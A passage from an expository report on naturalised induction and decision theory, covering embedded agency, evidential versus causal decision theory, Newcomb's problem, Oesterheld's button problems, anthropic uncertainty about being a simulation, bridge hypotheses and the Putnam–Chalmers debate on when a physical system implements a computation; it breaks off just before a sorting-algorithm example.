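# Naturalised induction and whether an agent should treat a copy of itself in another world as actual

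## An agent that has to find itself in its own picture of the world

In naturalised induction, a reasoner learns about the world while treating itself, its inputs and its thoughts as parts of that world. The subject lies between epistemology and decision theory, and people working on the foundations of artificial intelligence have written much of its literature. Whether the reasoner is a person, a robot or a program, it runs on something physical, which a full description of the world would include. A reasoner that compares several such descriptions therefore has to work out whether it appears in each one and, if so, where.

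Which things an agent counts as itself can affect what it decides to do. The agent exists, so any description of the world that doesn't contain it must be false. It therefore discards descriptions in which nothing counts as itself, and an act that would be disastrous under a discarded description may look harmless under the ones that remain. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in decision theory, drew attention to this in 2017 with a case in which pressing a button is right or wrong depending on whether a similar agent in another possible world counts as oneself.

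In this report, a world model is a complete description of one way the world might be, and the agent gives each world model a probability. An instance is a process in a world model that counts as the agent itself. A similar agent decides much as this one does, whether or not it counts as an instance. For example, two laptops running the same chess program might both contain instances of it. A different program that picks the same moves by another method is a similar agent, but people could disagree about whether it is an instance. The actual world is the one possible world that exists. It includes a planet in a distant galaxy even if nobody will ever visit it. But if a coin has landed tails, the world in which it landed heads does not exist, and neither do the people in it.

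### Outside the world and inside it

Formal models of learning commonly put the learner outside the thing it learns about. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Because he is outside the game, his head can be big enough to hold every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself.

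Learning is fairly simple for an agent that is separate from its environment. Suppose the learner and its environment are two machines that exchange single digits, each 0 or 1, and the learner considers four hypotheses: the environment always answers 0, always answers 1, repeats the learner's digit, or reverses it. Each starts with probability 1/4. The learner sends a 1 and gets a 1 back. "Always 1" and "repeats" both predicted that reply, so they rise to 1/2 each, and the other two drop to zero. The learner didn't need a hypothesis about where it was or what it was made of. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, is separate from its environment in the same way, which is why *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes it as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

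Demski and Garrabrant's second character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff as everything else in it. Her inputs have no clear boundary, and the world can also affect her in other ways. For example, a pill can alter her memory without first appearing to her as an observation. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold an exact model of it. Because the world is so much bigger than she is, it may also contain other things that work just as she does, including exact copies of her.

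When Emmy receives the digit 1, her task is harder than the one above. Her hypotheses describe whole worlds without marking which part is her input, so asking which hypotheses predicted a 1 is no longer enough. She has to ask which of these worlds contain somebody who received a 1, and whether that somebody is her. Thought experiments on this question usually set aside the agent's limited size and grant it complete world models, but the question is hard even then.

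The problem is older than Emmy. Rob Bensinger, in *Naturalized Induction*, sets out a task for designers of AI that he had already raised in December 2013: find an algorithm that predicts accurately from data while treating itself, its data and its own hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it believes in. Bensinger divided the task into five subproblems:

- Solomonoff bug-spotting, which means finding where Solomonoff induction, the standard formal ideal of a learner that stands outside its world, breaks down;
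- hypothesis idiom selection, the choice of a formal language for hypotheses, such as programs, automata or logical models;
- expressivity, or how wide a range of worlds the reasoner should be able to take seriously, given that people are unsure about such things as time travel;
- first-person reductionism, which asks for sensible prior probabilities over bridge hypotheses (claims about which physical process corresponds to which of the agent's observations or computations);
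- anthropics, meaning how to take account of one's own existence, including when there are several copies of the reasoner or it does not know which one it is.

Only some of the problems on this list require a view about what a self is. A programmer could make progress on the choice of formal language without one, but could not begin on first-person reductionism or anthropics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, made the self central to its version of the problem. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Nate Soares in which the agent must use its sensory data to infer a universe that "embeds (and computes)" the agent. Because the universe must compute the agent, a candidate universe has to produce the agent's thinking as well as the data the agent thinks about. The problem was still open ten years later, when *Formalizing Embeddedness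 Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examined one embedded version of AIXI and reported both positive and negative results.

### Evidence and causes

An agent that has probabilities over world models still needs a rule for choosing. Write *a* for an act, *o* for everything the agent has observed, *w* for a world model and *U(w)* for how good that world is by the agent's lights. Evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act on which, taken as evidence, expected utility is highest:

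$$\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid a, o)\, U(w)$$

The agent supposes that it does *a*, treats this as one more piece of news, and looks at what sort of world it would then expect to be in. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about:

$$\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid do(a), o)\, U(w)$$

The notation *do(a)* comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that an outside intervention sets the act, rather than the act's usual causes. The intervention changes the probabilities of the act's effects, but not of anything that comes before the act in the causal order, such as the agent's character, its past or any forecasts about it.

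The two rules usually agree, but they recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, the standard example. An agent may take an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor, say one that is right nine times in ten, has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 900,000 dollars on average and taking both is worth 101,000, so the agent takes one. Under CDT, the agent treats the million as already there or already missing. If *q* is the probability that it is there, the opaque box is worth *q* million dollars and both boxes are worth *q* million plus a thousand, so the agent takes both, whatever *q* is. *EDT and the Ostrich* gives the causal theorist's reason, which is that it is too late to change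 the contents and taking both causes a better result either way.

Philosophers have not settled which answer is right, and they hold more than two positions. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, criticise both theories and propose that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, then ask which output would have the best result. Their agent gets more money than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem.

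The predictor in Newcomb's problem could run a detailed simulation of the agent, in which case two things in the world would go through the same deliberation. Demski and Garrabrant group this problem with the prisoner's dilemma played between twins, where two robots with the same code and the same experiences each decide whether to cooperate. In both cases the world contains several things roughly like the agent. They observe that an agent may think it controls both copies or only its own, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself.

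### Choosing as if one had not yet looked

Both formulas contain *o*. The agent learns what it can, updates its probabilities and then chooses. An updateless agent instead chooses by the probabilities it held before an observation. Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to explain why anyone would want that.

Alice draws a card at random, High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then announces his probability *p* that the card is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's payoffs make it best for him to announce what he believes, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. In this case, Alice draws a Low. If she shows it, Bob announces zero and she loses nothing. If she hides it and Bob guesses 1/2, she loses 25 cents, so showing the card looks obviously right.

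But Bob knows how she reasons. If Alice would show a Low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, so she loses a full dollar whenever she draws a High. Showing Low cards therefore costs her 50 cents a game on average, while never showing costs 25 cents. Before the deal, she would want to commit to never showing. An updateless Alice doesn't need to commit in advance. She keeps a Low card hidden even after seeing it, because that is what would have seemed best before she looked.

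In the evidential version of this idea the formula changes only a little. The observation drops out, and the agent chooses a whole policy *π*, a rule that assigns an act to every observation it might make:

$$\max_\pi \sum_w P(w \mid \pi)\, U(w)$$

Alice can see that her card is Low, so she knows that the world in which she drew a High is not actual. Oddly, she still gives up 25 cents for the sake of that world. Demski and Garrabrant think the approach is elegant but limited. It makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation that might come up, and a real agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes.

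### Five worlds

In Oesterheld's example, an agent assigns a prior probability of 1/5 to each of five world models, which might be cellular automata (grids of cells that change step by step under fixed rules). The agent then observes *o*. Two of the worlds contain no agents, and a third contains agents but none that observes *o*. The remaining two each contain exactly one agent that observes *o*. The agent can do *a₁* or *a₂*, and the observer of *o* does *a₁* in one of these two worlds and *a₂* in the other.

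| World model | Contents | Prior | After *o* | After *o* and *a₁* | After *o* and *a₂* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w₁* | no agents | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *w₂* | no agents | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *w₃* | agents, none observing *o* | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *w₄* | one observer of *o*, who does *a₁* | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| *w₅* | one observer of *o*, who does *a₂* | 1/5 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The step from the priors to the next column is updating on existence: the agent gives probability zero to every world model that contains no instance of it with its present observations. Two fifths of the prior probability survives, split evenly, and after rescaling that makes 1/2 each. (If *w₄* held two observers of *o*, the agent would also need a rule for counting observers.)

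EDT uses the last two columns. Given *a₁*, only *w₄* is left, so the expected utility of *a₁* is *U(w₄)*, and that of *a₂* is *U(w₅)*. If *w₄* is the better world, an EDT agent does *a₁*, and its act settles which world is actual without changing *w₅*. Each world model is a complete description that already includes the agent's act, so when the agent learns what it does, it also learns which world it is in. CDT would need more information than the table provides. If *w₄* runs on fixed rules from a fixed starting state, then *w₄* with the other act in it is a different world, and the table doesn't specify which one.

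Oesterheld's example has a clear answer because it stipulates who observes *o* in each world. If *w₄* is worth 10 and *w₅* is worth 4, EDT does *a₁*. But *w₃*, which is worth −6, might contain a borderline process that handles something like *o* in a different format and ends up doing *a₁*. If the process is not an instance of the agent, EDT still does *a₁*. Counting it as an instance changes no cell in any grid, but it leaves three worlds consistent with the observation instead of two. Doing *a₁* would then make *w₃* and *w₄* equally likely, for an expected utility of 2. That is less than the 4 from *a₂*, so the agent should do *a₂*.

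The zeros also depend on the stipulation that the agent updates on its own existence. If the agent instead kept all five worlds in play, as Alice kept the High card in play, *w₁* and *w₂* would make no difference, since nothing in them varies with the agent's choice and they add the same amount to the value of each act. But *w₃* contains agents, and one of them may decide much as this agent does without being an instance of it. The agent's choice would then be evidence about what happens in a world it takes to be unreal. Alice could say that she would have been the one holding the High card, but the agent could not say that it would have been anyone in *w₃*. The five worlds therefore leave open which processes in a world model are instances of the agent, and how much weight, if any, a choice should give to worlds that contain none.

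## Two buttons in one world, and two buttons in two possible worlds

In the five-world example, the right act depended on whether a borderline process in *w₃* counted as an instance. Oesterheld (2017), in *Naturalized induction – a challenge for evidential and causal decision theory*, reduced the difficulty to two short problems. Both have the same agents, buttons and payoffs, but in one the two agents share a world, and in the other they are in separate, rival possible worlds.

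### One Button Per Agent

Two similar agents have the same utility function, and each lives in her own room with a button. Pressing the button creates 1 unit of utility if agent 1 does it in her room, and −50 if agent 2 does it in hers. You know that agent 1 is an instance of you. Should you press your button?

You can know that agent 1 is an instance of you without knowing which room you are in. If agent 2 is also an instance of you, two processes are having your present thoughts, and you could be either of them. If agent 2 is only a similar agent, you must be agent 1, and your button is the harmless one.

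A CDT agent looks only at what her own button will do. Let *r* be the probability that she is agent 2. Pressing is then worth

$$(1-r)\cdot 1 + r\cdot(-50) = 1 - 51r$$

Oesterheld's payoffs imply that she should press if *r* is below 1/51, or about 2%, though he doesn't work out any thresholds himself. If she is sure that agent 2 is not an instance, *r* is zero and she presses for a gain of 1. If she thinks that both agents are instances and gives each room a probability of 1/2, pressing loses 24.5 on average, so she doesn't press.

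An EDT agent also treats her choice as evidence about what the agent in the other room does. Suppose she is certain that she is agent 1, and let *d* be the amount by which her pressing raises the probability that agent 2 presses. Pressing is worth 1 − 50*d* more than not pressing, so she presses only if *d* is below 1/50. For agents who decide in much the same way, *d* will usually be far larger. If they always act alike, either both press, for a total of −49, or neither does, for a total of zero. An EDT agent therefore does not press, even when she is sure that agent 2 is somebody else.

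A single formula covers an agent who is unsure of both things. If the correlation is equally strong in both directions, pressing is worth

$$1 - 50d - 51r(1-d)$$

When *d* is 0, this is the CDT agent's sum. When *d* is 1, *r* drops out and the result is −49, so an EDT agent with a perfectly correlated partner doesn't need to know which room she is in. With weaker correlation, the result still depends on *r*.

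The correlation depends on what agent 2 knows. If she knew that her button was the costly one, she would not press it whatever agent 1 did, so agent 1's choice would be no evidence about hers. For their choices to be correlated, agent 2 must either be unable to tell which button she has or wrongly believe with conviction that she has the safe one. If she is wrongly convinced, agent 1 has some reason to distrust her own conviction, since agent 1 probably reached it in much the same way as agent 2. Two CDT agents who each decide that the other is somebody else and that their own button is safe will both press and end up with −49.

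### One Button Per World

Now suppose that there are two possible worlds, each with one agent in a room with a button. The button in world 1 creates 1 unit of utility and the button in world 2 creates −50. The agents are similar and have the same utility function, as before, and you know that the agent in world 1 is an instance of you. Should you press? (Each "world" here is really a pair of world models, one in which its agent presses and one in which she doesn't.)

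Oesterheld gives no prior probabilities, so we assume that each world has probability 1/2 and that the two agents are equally likely to press. If agent 2 is an instance of you, you might be in either world, and the expected value of pressing is half of 1 plus half of −50, or −24.5. CDT and EDT agree on this figure because only one of the worlds is actual and it contains only one button, so your choice can't be evidence about what happens in a second room there.

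If agent 2 is not an instance of you, nobody in world 2 is you. Since you exist, you give world 2 probability zero, and pressing is worth 1. This is true whether you follow CDT or EDT. Under EDT, your choice may still be excellent evidence about what agent 2 would do in world 2, just as it was evidence about the other room in One Button Per Agent. But because world 2 has probability zero, the loss of 50 there doesn't affect your expected utility.

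The table shows Oesterheld's advice for each case and the value of pressing compared to not pressing. The values follow from his payoffs, assuming that the two agents always act alike and that, where there are two instances, the agent thinks she is equally likely to be either.

| Problem | Is agent 2 an instance? | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent | yes | don't press (−24.5) | don't press (−49) |
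| One Button Per Agent | no | press (+1) | don't press (−49) |
| One Button Per World | yes | don't press (−24.5) | don't press (−24.5) |
| One Button Per World | no | press (+1) | press (+1) |

In both problems, a CDT agent has to know whether agent 2 is an instance of itself. An EDT agent has to know this only when the two agents are in different possible worlds.

She may also be unsure of the answer. Let *q* be her credence that agent 2 is an instance, assuming that the question has a factual answer, which Oesterheld doubts. World 1 certainly contains her, so it keeps its full weight of 1/2. World 2 contains her only with probability *q*, so updating on her existence leaves it with a weight of *q*/2. After rescaling, world 1 has probability 1/(1 + *q*) and world 2 has probability *q*/(1 + *q*). Pressing is therefore worth

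$$\frac{1 - 50q}{1 + q}$$

The expected gain from pressing is positive only if *q* is below 1/50. If *q* is 1/100, the agent expects to gain about 0.5 by pressing, and if it is 1/10, she expects to lose about 3.6. So pressing makes sense only if she is at least 98% sure that agent 2 is not an instance. When *q* is exactly 1/50, world 2 has a probability of 1/51, the same probability at which a CDT agent changes her decision in One Button Per Agent. In both problems she is weighing a gain of 1 against the chance that her own button is the one that causes the loss.

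An agent who does not update on her existence gets a different answer. She keeps the probability of each world at 1/2 and considers what would happen in each if she pressed. If agent 2 always does what she does, pressing is worth −24.5 whatever *q* is. If the correlation is weaker, pressing is worth 1/2 − 25*d*, which is half of the EDT agent's 1 − 50*d* in One Button Per Agent and becomes negative at the same value of *d*. She therefore treats two possible worlds much as an EDT agent treats two rooms in one world. Oesterheld's LZEDT works this way and never presses. The drawback is that an agent who is right about agent 2 gives up a guaranteed unit of utility for the sake of a world that doesn't exist.

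The agent believes that exactly one of the two worlds is actual, so if she thinks she is in world 1, she also thinks that there is no world 2. A commenter on Oesterheld's post asked whether "isn't actual" meant only that world 2 exists somewhere without the agent in it. Oesterheld replied that he meant world 2 doesn't exist.

This reply rules out an easy argument against pressing. If both worlds existed, agent 2's button would do damage whether or not she was an instance of anybody, and an EDT agent would refuse to press for the same reason as in One Button Per Agent. In Oesterheld's intended version, an agent who correctly judges that agent 2 is not an instance harms nobody by pressing.

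There is still a case for not pressing. Someone who shared the two agents' values, and had to give both the same rule before learning which world was actual, would value the rule "press" at −24.5 and the rule "don't press" at zero. Alice had a similar reason to hide her Low cards, but she might have drawn a High, whereas agent 1 could never have turned out to be agent 2 if agent 2 is not an instance.

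### A chooser who may be the predictor's simulation

Oesterheld remarks that One Button Per Agent is essentially Newcomb's problem for a chooser who might be the predictor's simulation. Suppose the predictor runs a detailed simulation of the chooser to predict what she will do. Agent 1 corresponds to the real chooser, agent 2 to the simulation, and pressing the button to taking both boxes. The real chooser gains a thousand dollars by taking both boxes, but she misses out on a million if the simulation takes both.

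A CDT agent who might be the simulation can therefore have a causal reason to take one box, because if she is the simulation, her choice comes before the predictor fills the box and determines what goes into it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate the result for an agent who thinks each possibility equally likely. Taking one box gains her a million dollars with probability 1/2 and loses her a thousand with probability 1/2, for an average gain of 499,500 dollars. With the same payoffs, a CDT agent takes one box if her probability of being the simulation exceeds 1/1001, which corresponds to the 1/51 threshold for the buttons.

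The idea is older than Oesterheld's post. The statistician Radford Neal set it out in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He mentions that the journal *Mind* had rejected his paper on it twenty years earlier, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had reached it independently in a 2005 blog post. Neal began by asking how anyone could predict people so accurately. Almost any memory might affect a difficult choice, so he thought the predictor would have to measure the chooser's brain in detail and simulate her thinking. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious too. The chooser would then be unable to tell whether she was the simulation.

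Neal used this to answer a well-known argument for taking both boxes. The philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined a friend who can see inside both boxes and would certainly advise taking both. Neal replied that if the chooser is the simulation, the friend may not be there, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise taking one box.

The prediction also works only if the chooser can't tell whether she is in the simulation. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, points out that the simulation would otherwise be useless to the predictor. A simulated chooser who knew she was simulated could take one box, and the real one could take both. Treutlein adds that this uncertainty makes an agent's reasoning "more updateless", because she has to choose without knowing where in the thought experiment she is.

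However, a CDT agent will take one box only if the simulation cares what the real chooser gets. Neal assumed that it would feel some sympathy for her, or that both of them meant to give the money to charity. In *Can you control the past?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared cases with and without this concern for the real chooser. When both versions care only about the real chooser, his figures give the same advantage of 499,500 dollars to taking one box. He then supposed that each version cares only about itself and that the predictor will shut the simulation down straight after its choice, so the simulation gets nothing either way. If the agent is 99% confident that both versions will take both boxes, she expects 5,000 dollars from taking one box and 5,500 from taking two, so she takes both. Taking both boxes has the same 500-dollar advantage whatever she expects the two versions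 to do.

Oesterheld avoids this difficulty by giving his two agents the same utility function, so agent 2 minds the loss of 50 as much as agent 1 does. This also limits what we can conclude about selfish agents from the buttons. Carlsmith's main example against CDT is the twin prisoner's dilemma, played by two programs. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself, and each wants money only for itself. A CDT agent that is unsure which program it is still takes the thousand, because doing so leaves it a thousand dollars better off whichever one it is. Both programs therefore end up with a thousand when they could have had a million each.

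### Prediction without simulation

Carlsmith also objects that the predictor might not need a simulation, since it might go by the chooser's genes or by how people very like her have chosen. He imagines twins who know which one they are because one has a blue hat and the other a red one. He thinks they should cooperate if their choices are still correlated closely enough and cooperation is valuable enough. A CDT agent in the blue hat won't cooperate, because she knows she isn't the one in the red hat. In One Button Per Agent, this is the case where agent 2 doesn't count as an instance and only the EDT agent leaves the button alone.

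Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, accepts that the answer depends on how the prediction works. He describes predictors that could exist today, which examine people and exploit ordinary statistical patterns. With the usual prizes, EDT recommends one box if such a predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. Neal argues that people facing such a predictor should take both boxes, as CDT recommends. He thinks that only a simulation of the chooser's thoughts could make the predictions nearly perfect, and that CDT then recommends one box. On his account, a rational person therefore needs to know whether the predictor runs a simulation that she might be.

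However, a comment under Oesterheld's post recalls an argument by Stuart Armstrong that it shouldn't matter whether the predictor simulates you, in which case you might be the simulation, or merely predicts you. Cooper and colleagues suggest a way to defend this within CDT. Perhaps whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. If the prediction is certain to match her act, she could treat it as an exact copy of herself and consider that she might be "in" it, even though nobody has run a simulation.

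They then consider a CDT agent with such beliefs who faces a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. She can imagine that the predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates her and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. This makes the predictor 75% accurate, but the heads world contains one instance of her and the tails world contains two, so she needs a rule for dividing her credence among them. If she keeps her credence in each world at 1/2, she has a probability of 1/4 of being the simulation. If she instead weights each world by how many instances it contains, the probability is 1/3. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right, but both probabilities are far above the threshold of 1/1001, so a CDT agent takes one box either way.

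A harder example involves Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora, who have been caught robbing a bank. Each can stay silent (cooperate) or testify against the other (defect). Theodora must decide twice, and a drug will make her forget the first time. If she testifies either time, it counts against Dorothea. Dorothea thinks that Theodora's probability of staying silent rises with her own, along a particular curve. Cooper and colleagues show that the same curve would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea before each decision and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas choosing and one real one, so Dorothea assigns a probability of 6/7 to being simulated.

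With those beliefs, CDT can endorse the policy Dorothea would have wanted to commit to beforehand, which is to stay silent with a probability of about 0.88. If she expects to follow it, she has no causal reason to change her mind. But CDT can equally endorse always testifying, or staying silent with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy available to her. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that beliefs of this sort can make the best advance policy acceptable to CDT whenever the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's own. If the other party's behaviour jumps abruptly, in some cases no reasonable set of beliefs can make that policy acceptable.

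Nobody in the story is really simulating Dorothea. Her 6/7 is a way to make a CDT agent consider a correlation that an EDT agent would have considered anyway. Oesterheld explains that she needs it because CDT gives no weight to control through correlation, so a CDT agent can take account of her influence over somebody else's choice only if she believes she might be that person.

By the same method, the agent should not press in One Button Per World. If agent 2 always acts as she does, the method treats agent 2 as her copy and assigns a probability of 1/2 to her being in world 2, which makes pressing worth −24.5. But in Dorothea's case, Theodora certainly exists, and the imaginary simulations only help Dorothea account for what Theodora will do. In One Button Per World, the agent's only reason to think that world 2 might be actual is that the method treats agent 2 as her copy.

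## When a physical process counts as running the agent

To find itself in a world model, an agent needs a bridge hypothesis, which links a description of physical things to a claim about what somebody in that world observes and thinks. Bensinger illustrates this with an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees coloured patches in sets of four and tries to predict the next set. So far Cai has seen these sets, in order: cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta; cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow; cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta; and cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow.

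Cai believes it is the black tile in the middle of a three-by-three grid. Every tile is white, grey or black, and the tiles change from moment to moment under fixed laws. A tile can affect only the tiles directly above, below and beside it, so Cai takes the four patches to be its view of its four neighbours, in the order south, west, north, east.

Cai still has to work out which colour goes with which shade. Under Hypothesis A, black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta. The northern patch was cyan only in the third set, so the northern tile must have turned black and then white again. Cai needs fairly complicated laws to explain that. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black, and black tiles have a rule and an exception of their own. Under Hypothesis B, grey and white tiles swap shades and nothing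 else happens. The northern tile was really grey in the third set, and grey tiles look cyan when they are to the north. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but their predictions differ.

Hypothesis A has a simple bridge and complicated physics, and Hypothesis B has the reverse, so Cai can't choose between them on their physics alone. If complicated bridges carried no penalty, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a special rule linking each atom to some elaborate experience. If Cai insisted on the simplest possible bridge, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own experiences. Cai needs to count the complexity of both the physics and the bridge, as Solomonoff induction does by measuring program length.

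Cai also has to work out where its own reasoning happens. One black tile is far too simple to do it, so either the reasoning happens outside the grid or the tiles have much smaller parts that Cai has not yet discovered. A bridge hypothesis can also link a thought or a decision to the hardware that carries it out.

### Why the bridge has to stay open to revision

An agent needs some link between its data and its hypotheses because the two come in different formats. It receives "yellow", while its hypotheses describe tiles, atoms or fields. Even a machine that had reduced its visual field to ones and zeros and examined its own transistors under a microscope would still have to find out whether a positive voltage represented a one or a zero.

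Programmers could build in a fixed rule. Bensinger thinks this is dangerous because they don't know for certain how the machine's perceptions arise from physics, and preventing the machine from revising the rule would not make the rule correct. The rule might work for the original hardware but fail once the machine has a new sensor or has moved part of its visual processing onto a different kind of chip. Bensinger gives a historical comparison in the discussion under his next post, *Bridge Collapse* (2014). Somebody building such a machine at the start of the twentieth century might have felt safe defining "physical" as "made of atoms", and the machine could then never have considered anything else.

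The machine also needs to know which physical conditions, such as an anvil landing on it, would leave it with no observations. It cannot learn this part of the bridge by trying it out, so it has to form any correct belief about its own destruction beforehand, from what it knows about its hardware.

In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger considers whether an agent that fully understood itself, in a purely physical world, could do without bridges by merging its beliefs about its sensations into its beliefs about physics. He concedes that bridges are "extremely awkward", but argues that even if the world is of one kind, the agent still needs two kinds of process to learn about it: one that takes in data and one that holds expectations. Cai would see colours but predict nothing if it had only data, and its beliefs about the grid would never change if it had only expectations. If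 it had both but no link between them, it would collect data and then discard it.

The only possible way out he knew of was updateless decision theory, which needs no bridges because it has no hypotheses that the agent updates. He said he didn't understand the theory well enough to know whether it worked. A commenter described another formal approach, in which the agent starts with an innate model of reality and translates every later hypothesis into it. This approach needs no separate list of bridges because the innate model already contains some.

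So an agent has to judge candidate bridges, and a sufficiently contrived bridge can connect almost any two things. In the five-world example, the borderline process in *w₃* handled something like the observation *o* in a different format. Whether it observed *o* depends on which translations between formats are legitimate. Philosophers of mind have argued about the more general question of when a physical system implements a computation.

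### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each one. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) goes through the proof using a rock as the example.

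An automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, can be matched to the rock's states from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, since radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it slightly. We can call the range of states it passes through in the first minute *s₁*, in the second *s₂*, and so on up to *s₇*. If we define A as "*s₁* or *s₃* or *s₅* or *s₇*" and B as "*s₂* or *s₄* or *s₆*", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input, however many states it has.

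In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind his back. Some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as WordStar, an early word processor, so on the textbook definition of computation the wall is running WordStar. If the wall is big enough, it is also running whatever program a brain runs.

Putnam and Searle were attacking the idea that computation explains the mind, but their arguments would also make an agent's updating on its own existence nearly useless. If every rock runs every agent, then every world model with a rock in it contains an instance of the agent, and the agent can rule out hardly any world models.

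Searle expected a stricter definition of computation to block the result, but thought his main point would still hold. He argued that a voltage is a 1 only because somebody treats it as a 1, so nobody could discover by physics alone that a thing is a computer. A heart, in contrast, pumps blood whether or not anyone describes it that way.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam's definition covers only what the rock happened to do. A system implements an automaton only if, were it in a state corresponding to A, it *would* go on to one corresponding to B. The rock fails this test because a slightly different gust of wind at 12:03 could have put it in a state on neither list. It also fails if the automaton's table has entries that this run never uses, say from C to D, because nothing about the rock corresponds to them.

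Chalmers then shows that a defender of Putnam can easily repair the argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably runs through a long sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it, such as a scratch on the surface. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the unused dial settings supply states to stand for C and D. Every system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input, even under the stricter definition. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because they only follow a fixed sequence of states, whereas a person would have acted differently if the world had been different.

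It is harder to show that a system trivially implements an automaton that takes input, but Chalmers repairs the argument for this case too. If a system has a dial and a memory that enters a new state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a list of all inputs so far, it implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. For example, one machine answers zero to any number. Another does a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime, then answers zero either way. If the first machine has a dial and records its inputs, it implements the second, although it never does any arithmetic.

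He avoids this result by requiring more structure inside each state. A state of what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton is a list of parts, and the table gives the next value of each part in terms of the others. In a real implementation, each part must correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the table describes. To fake that, every region would have to record the previous contents of all the regions. With only three parts, the system would triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, so no ordinary rock or wall could do it.

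Chalmers mentions two unresolved problems. Astronomically large fakes are still logically possible, and he thinks they shouldn't count, but he has no worked-out rule to exclude them. The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, because ordinary computers with virtual memory move the same data from place to place.

### How far this helps an agent looking for itself

An agent can't dismiss the first problem as easily as Chalmers does. He is interested in physically possible systems, but an agent's world models may include grids of unlimited size with laws quite unlike ours. Some of these could have room for the fakes. The agent would need either a better definition or a reason to give such worlds very little probability.

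Fakes of Putnam's kind may do only limited harm to decisions. Suppose *w₁* in the five-world example contains a wall that, under some contrived mapping, has gone through all the agent's thoughts up to now. Somebody chose the mapping to fit the past, so it gives no information about what the wall's molecules will do next. The agent's choice is therefore no evidence about the wall. If the wall is equally likely to "do" *a₁* or *a₂* next, then *w₁* has a probability of 1/3 after either act. With *w₄* worth 10 and *w₅* worth 4, the advantage of *a₁* falls from 6 to 4, but *a₁* is still the better act.

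The processes that can change a decision are those that actually decide much as the agent does, like the second agent in the button problems. Chalmers's definition tells us whether a given system implements a given automaton, but the agent has to supply the automaton, so the definition doesn't settle whether the second agent counts. Chalmers accepts that a brain implements many automata at once, at different levels of detail, and that which of them we mention may depend on our purposes. If the agent describes itself neuron by neuron, probably only an exact duplicate will match. If it describes itself as "something that weighs up its options and then decides about a button", the second agent matches too. Whether a system matches a given description is an objective matter, but Chalmers gives no rule for deciding which description picks out the agent.

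Another dispute is whether unused possibilities should matter at all. Chalmers notes that the philosopher Tim Maudlin asked in 1989 whether blocking a connection in an idle part of a system could really change what the system is experiencing. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, takes up a weaker form of Putnam's argument. He claims only that, over a limited period, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, the series of states the automaton goes through on one particular run.

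Suppose we know every move a chess program's opponent will make, and we delete all the code the program won't use in that game. The trimmed program goes through nearly the same steps and plays the same moves, but it would break down in any other game, so it doesn't implement the full program under Chalmers's definition. Somebody who thinks experience depends only on what actually happens would say that the two programs have the same experiences, if they have any. On that view, an agent that looks for processes with the same experiences as its own could find itself in processes that don't implement it under Chalmers's definition.

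### Four tests that disagree

An agent might count a process as itself on any of four grounds:

- it runs the same program;
- it would give the same output for every possible input;
- its output is correlated with the agent's, so that each is evidence about the other;
- it is indistinguishable from the inside, meaning that the agent could not tell from its own observations and thoughts whether it was that process.

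Two identical laptops running the same chess program in the same position meet all four tests. Oesterheld uses two methods of sorting a list to show how the tests can give different results.

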